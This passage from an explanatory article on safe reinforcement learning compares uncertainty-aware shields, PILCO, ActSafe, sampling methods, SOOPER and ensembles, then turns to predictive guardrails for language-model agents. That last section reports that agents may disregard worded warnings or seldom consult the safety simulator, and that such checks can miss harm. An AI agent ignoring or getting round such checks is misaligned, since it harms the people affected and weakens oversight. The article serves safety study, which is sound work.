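| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the shield let the program take the risky road, and 40% of the final runs were unsafe. A lookahead of 100 steps removed the danger but reduced the reward by 46%. At the gravity well, increasing the lookahead from 100 to 200 steps eliminated most of the remaining reward and prevented only a few more crashes. Part of this loss probably comes from the intervals, since the worst-case calculation adds up their width at every step. Accumulated model error makes an interval filter block more and more actions, whereas it can cause a plug-in filter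 to miss a danger.

Intervals did not always make the final policy safer. In a test where one aircraft must avoid another, 8.3% of the final runs were unsafe despite the 5% limit. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the program first finds a mediocre route, and the intervals for that route narrow as it collects data there. Unexplored routes keep their wide intervals, so the shield treats them as more dangerous and keeps the program on the mediocre route even if a safer one exists. A shield that assumes the best case within the intervals avoids this problem because it lets the program explore other routes, but it allows more risk at the beginning.

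For the same reason, the program bypasses the shield at 5% of its steps and picks at random from all actions. When Brorholt and colleagues restricted these random choices to allowed actions, the program missed better routes in two of the environments. But over 100 steps, there is a 99.4% chance of at least one unfiltered choice, so even the Hoeffding version can't guarantee safety during training. That version also sometimes failed to become precise enough to be useful.

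### Known or smooth transitions

Several methods have stronger guarantees because they never estimate transition probabilities. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper, offers strict guarantees during and after training if the safety-relevant part of the MDP is known. Turchetta and colleagues also assumed known transitions in their 2016 Mars rover simulation, which used Gaussian processes.

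*Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) allows unknown transitions but assumes that they are deterministic and that similar actions from similar states have similar results. Suppose a robot at position 10 m drives forward and reaches 11 m. If results can differ by at most 1.2 times the difference between starting points, the same action from 10.5 m must end between 10.4 and 11.6 m. The robot may try it if that whole range is known to be safe. More observations can narrow the range, because the result must be consistent with all of them.

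The guarantee is certain rather than probable, because one trial settles a deterministic transition and the smoothness limit covers the untried ones. The gas turbine's safety function lacked this kind of smoothness assumption when it extrapolated toward higher fuel. The guarantee depends on the factor of 1.2, which Bıyık and colleagues assume someone has estimated beforehand. Overestimating it only slows exploration, but underestimating it can send the robot into danger. They call the smoothness assumption mild and say that most domains satisfy it. It fails at the edge of a gully, where two robots can start a centimetre apart and make the same move, yet one stays on the path and the other falls to the bottom.

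## Learned simulators in robotics and software agents

Counting transitions works when a machine returns to the same state many times. A car or a robot arm almost never does, because its position and speed vary continuously. Its software therefore fits a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Researchers call this function a dynamics model or a world model, and a planner can use it as a simulator. The function returns a prediction for any input, including states the machine has never been near, and a single predicted state doesn't show how far the input was from the training data.

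### PILCO

In *PILCO*, Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) showed that a machine can learn a task from seconds of experience if its planner accounts for the model's uncertainty. Their program swung up and balanced a pendulum on a real cart after 17.5 seconds of data. Control engineers had long treated estimated parameters as exact, a practice they called the certainty equivalence principle.

PILCO records each state and action with the change in state that followed, and fits a Gaussian process to these records. The fit depends on a kernel $k$, a function that sets how similar the changes at two inputs should be and falls toward zero as the inputs move apart. For a new input $x$, the predicted change has this mean and variance:

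$$m(x)=k_x^\top(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y\qquad\quad s^2(x)=k(x,x)-k_x^\top(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}k_x$$

Here $y$ is the vector of recorded changes, $K$ is the matrix of kernel values between recorded inputs, $k_x$ is the vector of kernel values between $x$ and the recorded inputs, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance.

Suppose the only data is one noise-free record of a robot moving 0.5 m in one step, and the standard deviation of the change in position was 1 m before this record. The kernel's length-scale is the distance over which similarity fades.

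| Distance from the record, in length-scales | Mean predicted change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 m | 0 |
| 1 | 0.30 m | 0.80 m |
| 2 | 0.07 m | 0.99 m |
| 3 | 0.01 m | 1.00 m |

Far from the data, the predicted mean reverts to no change, so a simulator that keeps only the mean predicts that the robot stands still. If the data contain no records of full throttle near the edge of a gully, a plug-in check based on the mean will classify full throttle there as safe.

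To evaluate a policy, PILCO starts from a distribution of initial states, predicts the distribution one step later, and uses each prediction as the input for the next. The exact distributions soon become intractable, so PILCO replaces each one with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance. It adds up the expected costs and adjusts the policy to lower the total. The machine then tries the new policy, and PILCO adds the results to its data and refits the model.

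### Removing only the uncertainty

Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, tested whether a program could still learn a task when it ignored its model's uncertainty. The program had to swing a pendulum upright on a simulated cart and balance it within 2.5 seconds. Learning succeeded 94.52% of the time with the full Gaussian process and about 83% with a faster approximation that tends to understate the variance. When the program used only the Gaussian process's mean, learning succeeded 0% of the time, even though the program still carried forward the uncertainty about the starting state.

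The mean-only version failed because small changes to the policy barely changed its predicted cost. PILCO's cost is near 0 at the target and levels off at 1 farther away. Early data contain no states near the target, so the mean predictions stay far from it, where the cost is nearly flat. Suppose, in one dimension, that the tip of the pendulum is 1 m from the target and the cost has a width of 0.25 m, as in the experiment. If the predicted position is exact, the expected cost falls by only 0.005 per metre of progress. If the position has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the expected cost falls by 0.29 per metre, about 54 times as fast, because part of the distribution already reaches the target.

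The 0% is therefore a failure to learn, and nothing in the task was dangerous. Uncertainty made the planner bolder here, because far from the target it favored states with uncertain outcomes. Obstacles can reverse this effect. Deisenroth and colleagues report that after they added a penalty for collisions, PILCO found paths around obstacles without hitting any, even during training, because its early policies kept their distance while the model was uncertain.

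PILCO also understates one kind of uncertainty because it treats model error as fresh noise at every step, as if the transition probabilities were redrawn each time. A fitted model's errors tend to recur, so they add up over a run instead of partly cancelling. Deisenroth and Rasmussen acknowledge this weakness, but say that the normal approximation is usually conservative and that their simulated predictions were usually not overconfident.

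### How a planner finds a model's errors

Suppose the robot at the gully learns a model of one action, braking hard until it stops. Its brakes slow it by 2 m/s every second, so from speed $v$ it needs $v^2/4$ metres. The program has data only for speeds of 1, 2 and 3 m/s, where the stopping distances are 0.25, 1 and 2.25 m, and fits a straight line to them:

$$\text{predicted distance}=v-0.83$$

Within the data, this line is never off by more than 17 cm. If the edge is 1 m away, the planner picks 1.83 m/s as the highest speed at which the robot can still stop. The robot stops after 0.84 m, short of the edge.

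If the edge is 4 m away, the planner picks 4.83 m/s, although the highest safe speed is 4 m/s. The robot needs 5.8 m to stop, so it goes over the edge. The model is reasonably accurate at the speeds where it was tested, but the planner picks a speed outside that range because higher speeds score better and the model underestimates the stopping distance there.

This is called model exploitation. It resembles the selection of underestimated risks among a list of actions, but a learned simulator gives the planner far more to choose from. PILCO's policy for the cart had 305 adjustable numbers, and the planner could change all of them together. Many planners also follow the slope of the predicted cost. If the predicted cost is the true cost $c$ plus an error $e$, its slope is

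$$\nabla\hat c=\nabla c+\nabla e$$

The planner moves partly toward plans with lower true cost and partly toward plans whose cost the model underestimates more. Far from the training data, the model's error can change quickly, and the second effect can outweigh the first.

A more thorough planner is more likely to find such errors. Carrying out the plan corrects the model, but doing so at the gully means losing a robot.

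### Holding the limit in every plausible model

Several recent methods require a policy to be safe in many models at once. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, fit a Gaussian process and define the plausible models as those that stay within $\beta_n$ standard deviations of its mean everywhere. If $J_c(\pi,f)$ is the expected total harm of policy $\pi$ in model $f$, and $d$ is the harm budget, the policy must satisfy

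$$\max_{f\in\mathcal Q_n}J_c(\pi,f)\le d$$

where $\mathcal Q_n$ is the set of plausible models after $n$ episodes. Among the policies that pass, the program first tries those with the most uncertain outcomes. This shrinks the set and lets more policies pass. Later it switches to maximising reward.

As and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum and a simulated cart with a pole, each for ten episodes. The full method incurred no safety costs while learning, but a version that planned with the mean model alone was unsafe. The full method's caution left it with a lower final reward than the unsafe versions.

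The maximum over all plausible models is too hard to compute exactly, so ActSafe approximates it in practice. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with a finite number of sampled models $f^1,\dots,f^M$ and require

$$J_c(\pi,f^m)\le d-\Delta\quad\text{for every }m$$

The margin $\Delta$ covers the gap between the true dynamics and the nearest sample. The experiments used 30 samples on the same two kinds of task and compared the method with a version that applied the limit only to the mean. The full method stayed within the limit in every episode, while the mean-only version broke it in both tasks.

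Another test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind a stack of tyres. The experiment measured harm as the kinetic energy lost in collisions. An ensemble of neural networks, each trained separately on the same task, replaced the Gaussian process, and the program started from recorded drives. The car stayed safe when the limit on harm applied to every member of the ensemble, but there was more harm during training when the limit applied only to the average estimate of future harm.

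SOOPER, the method of Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, adds a backup policy. At each step, the program estimates the discounted harm of taking the proposed action and then handing over to a cautious policy. Its estimate includes a penalty for uncertainty:

$$Q(s,a)=E\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\big)\right]$$

where $c$ is the harm at each step and $\sigma_n$ is the model's uncertainty. If the harm so far plus this estimate reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over. Unlike the drone planner's limit, the check therefore keeps account of the risk already taken. SOOPER stayed within its limits in five simulated tasks and on a real race car, where it also earned about twice the reward of the cautious policy. The main experiments compare it with other algorithms, so they don't show how much of the safety comes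 from the uncertainty penalty.

| Study and task | How uncertainty enters the limit | Result with uncertainty | Result with the mean only |
|---|---|---|---|
| As and colleagues, pendulum and cart | worst plausible model | no safety costs | unsafe |
| Vignola and colleagues, pendulum and cart | each of 30 sampled models | within the limit | limit broken in both tasks |
| Vignola and colleagues, real race car | each network in the ensemble | within the limit | higher costs |
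| Wendl and colleagues, five simulations and a real race car | penalty on predicted harm | within the limit | not part of the main comparison |

The mean-only comparisons are good evidence that the uncertainty matters, because they leave most of the method unchanged. They are weaker evidence of how safe the full methods are. Vignola and colleagues repeated each simulated task five times and the race car test three times. Even if no run breaks the safety limit, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that another run would break it is 45% after five runs and 63% after three. In one additional test, the program drew new sample models after every episode, and the reported average and spread for the cart are consistent with one run in five exceeding the limit of 1.5 by about 0.13.

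### What the theorems assume

Each of the three methods has a theorem showing that, with a stated probability, expected harm stays within the budget in every episode. ActSafe's theorem assumes that the noise is normally distributed, that the true dynamics and the harm function change smoothly, and that the program starts with at least one safe policy. It also assumes a bound $B$ on how complicated the dynamics can be, as measured by the kernel. The other two theorems make similar assumptions.

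The designer has to supply $B$, and the width of the plausible set depends on it. In the version that Vignola and colleagues use, the set extends

$$\beta_n=B+\sqrt{2\left(\Gamma_n+1+\ln(D/\delta)\right)}$$

standard deviations from the mean, where $D$ is the number of state variables and $\Gamma_n$ is the most that the data so far could have taught the model. With $B=1$, $\Gamma_n=10$, four state variables and $\delta$ at 5%, this gives about 6.5 standard deviations, compared with the customary two for a single prediction at 95% confidence. If $B$ is really 5, the set has to extend about 10.5 standard deviations, and a narrower one may exclude the true dynamics.

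For the sampling method, the theorem also requires enough samples that at least one is probably very close to the true dynamics. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, harm is at most 1 per step, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, there are four state variables, and the known safe policy is one unit below the budget. At least one sample must then match the true dynamics to within 0.000005 in every variable, for every state and action. If one sample in a million is that close, the program needs about three million samples for 95% confidence. The experiments used 30, the same number as ActSafe, to keep the amount of computation comparable. Vignola and colleagues call their requirement a worst-case bound and report that far fewer samples were enough in practice.

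SOOPER's theorem avoids sampling but requires a very large penalty. With a discount of 0.99, four state variables, harm of at most 1 per step, noise of 0.1, a kernel bounded by 1 and $\beta=2$, the formula gives $\lambda=5{,}940$. An uncertainty of only 0.001 at every step then adds 594 to the predicted total harm, although the true total can't exceed 100. With a penalty this large, the cautious policy would have to take over almost everywhere until the model became extremely accurate.

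Like the theorems on risk budgets, all three limit only expected harm and assume that every episode starts afresh.

### When the networks agree and are wrong

Gaussian processes need a lot of computation when there is a large amount of data or the inputs are camera images, so practical systems usually use neural networks. Training adjusts a network's weights until its predictions match the recorded next states. The network can also predict a spread for each outcome, but this covers only randomness in the outcomes, not uncertainty about whether the network's predictions are correct. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a single network tends to be overconfident on inputs unlike its training data.

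The usual remedy is an ensemble of networks that start from different random weights and sometimes learn from different samples of the data. The networks tend to agree where the data constrain them and often differ elsewhere. The survey calls this disagreement a proxy for model uncertainty. MOPO, a method that learns from a fixed dataset, subtracts a multiple of the disagreement from the predicted reward, which makes the planner less likely to exploit the model where the networks disagree.

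An ensemble whose networks disagree is still not a confidence set, and even in the best case a handful of networks is too few. Suppose five networks were independent draws from a correct belief about the dynamics. The true dynamics would then be like a sixth draw, so for a plan fixed beforehand, the true risk would have a one-in-six chance of being the highest of the six. A check that uses the highest of the five risk estimates would therefore underestimate the risk 17% of the time. Reducing this to 5% takes 19 networks, and reducing it to 1% takes 99. If the planner uses the same networks to choose its plan, the chance of an underestimate is likely to be higher.

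Real networks are not independent draws, because they learn from the same records and usually have the same structure. Suppose the program in the braking example has ten measurements at each of the three speeds, with 5 cm of noise, and fits many straight lines to random resamples of them. At 4.83 m/s, the lines' predictions have a standard deviation of only about 7 cm, but all are about 1.8 m too low. The lines agree because none of them can curve. Neural networks built from the common piecewise-linear units also continue in straight lines far enough from their data.

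Recalibration stretches an ensemble's error margins until they cover the right share of outcomes in test data. For the braking lines, margins of about 7.1 standard deviations contain the true stopping distance at every speed from 1 to 3 m/s. The planner still drives too fast when the edge is 4 m away:

| Margin added to the predicted distance | Speed chosen | True stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
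| none | 4.83 m/s | 5.8 m |
| 3 standard deviations | 4.65 m/s | 5.4 m |
| 7.1 standard deviations, after recalibration | 4.42 m/s | 4.9 m |
| none needed, with the true formula | 4.00 m/s | 4.0 m |

The test data came from slow drives, so they could not show how large the error becomes at higher speeds. More slow drives would bring the lines closer together without reducing the error they share. A few careful stops from 4 m/s on open ground would reveal it. A Gaussian process has a related weakness. Its uncertainty grows away from the data, but the kernel determines how fast, and fitting the kernel to slow drives may overestimate how smooth the dynamics are.

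In tests with camera images, ActSafe treats the members of an ensemble as the whole set of plausible models. It first collects 200,000 steps of data without any penalty for unsafe behaviour, because As and colleagues say that safety is impractical with untrained networks and no other knowledge. It then broke the safety limits much less than the methods it was compared with. This supports ensembles as a practical safeguard, but the theorem's assumption that the true dynamics lie in the set is no longer justified. Wendl and colleagues likewise prove SOOPER's guarantee for a calibrated model but use the spread of an ensemble in practice. They report that the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were reliable in their tests.

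### Language models that predict consequences

Software agents built on language models click buttons, edit files and send messages. Some recent guardrails use a language model to predict an action's consequences before the agent carries it out. *SafePred* (2026) uses such predictions for agents that operate a computer, and reports safer behaviour on OS-Harm, a benchmark of harmful computer use. Its failure analysis found that the quality of the model's reasoning and of the written safety policy limited how well the guardrail worked.

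*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that predictions can remain unreliable, and that even reliable ones may not influence the agent's decision as intended. The paper also cites earlier work in which agents misread the simulator's predictions or seldom consulted it, and in which forcing them to use it did not consistently help. A numerical safety check rejects a plan when the computed risk is too high, whereas an agent that receives a warning in words may carry on anyway.

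A guardrail that relies on one predicted outcome can also miss harm even when the model knows the right probabilities. If an action deletes important files 10% of the time, a language model that describes one randomly drawn outcome will miss the harm 90% of the time, and one that describes the most likely outcome will always miss it. Ten independent, randomly drawn predictions would reveal the harm at least once 65% of the time, but *DreamGuard* (2026) notes that this kind of look-ahead can already require a lot of computation for each action.

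As with the drone planner's simulated flights, repeating a prediction doesn't reveal errors that the model makes every time. If the model hasn't learned that a certain command empties a folder, all ten predictions may omit the deletion. A second model helps only if it doesn't make the same errors. SafePred's smaller predictor, for instance, learned from a larger model's predictions, so it may well have inherited some of that model's mistakes.
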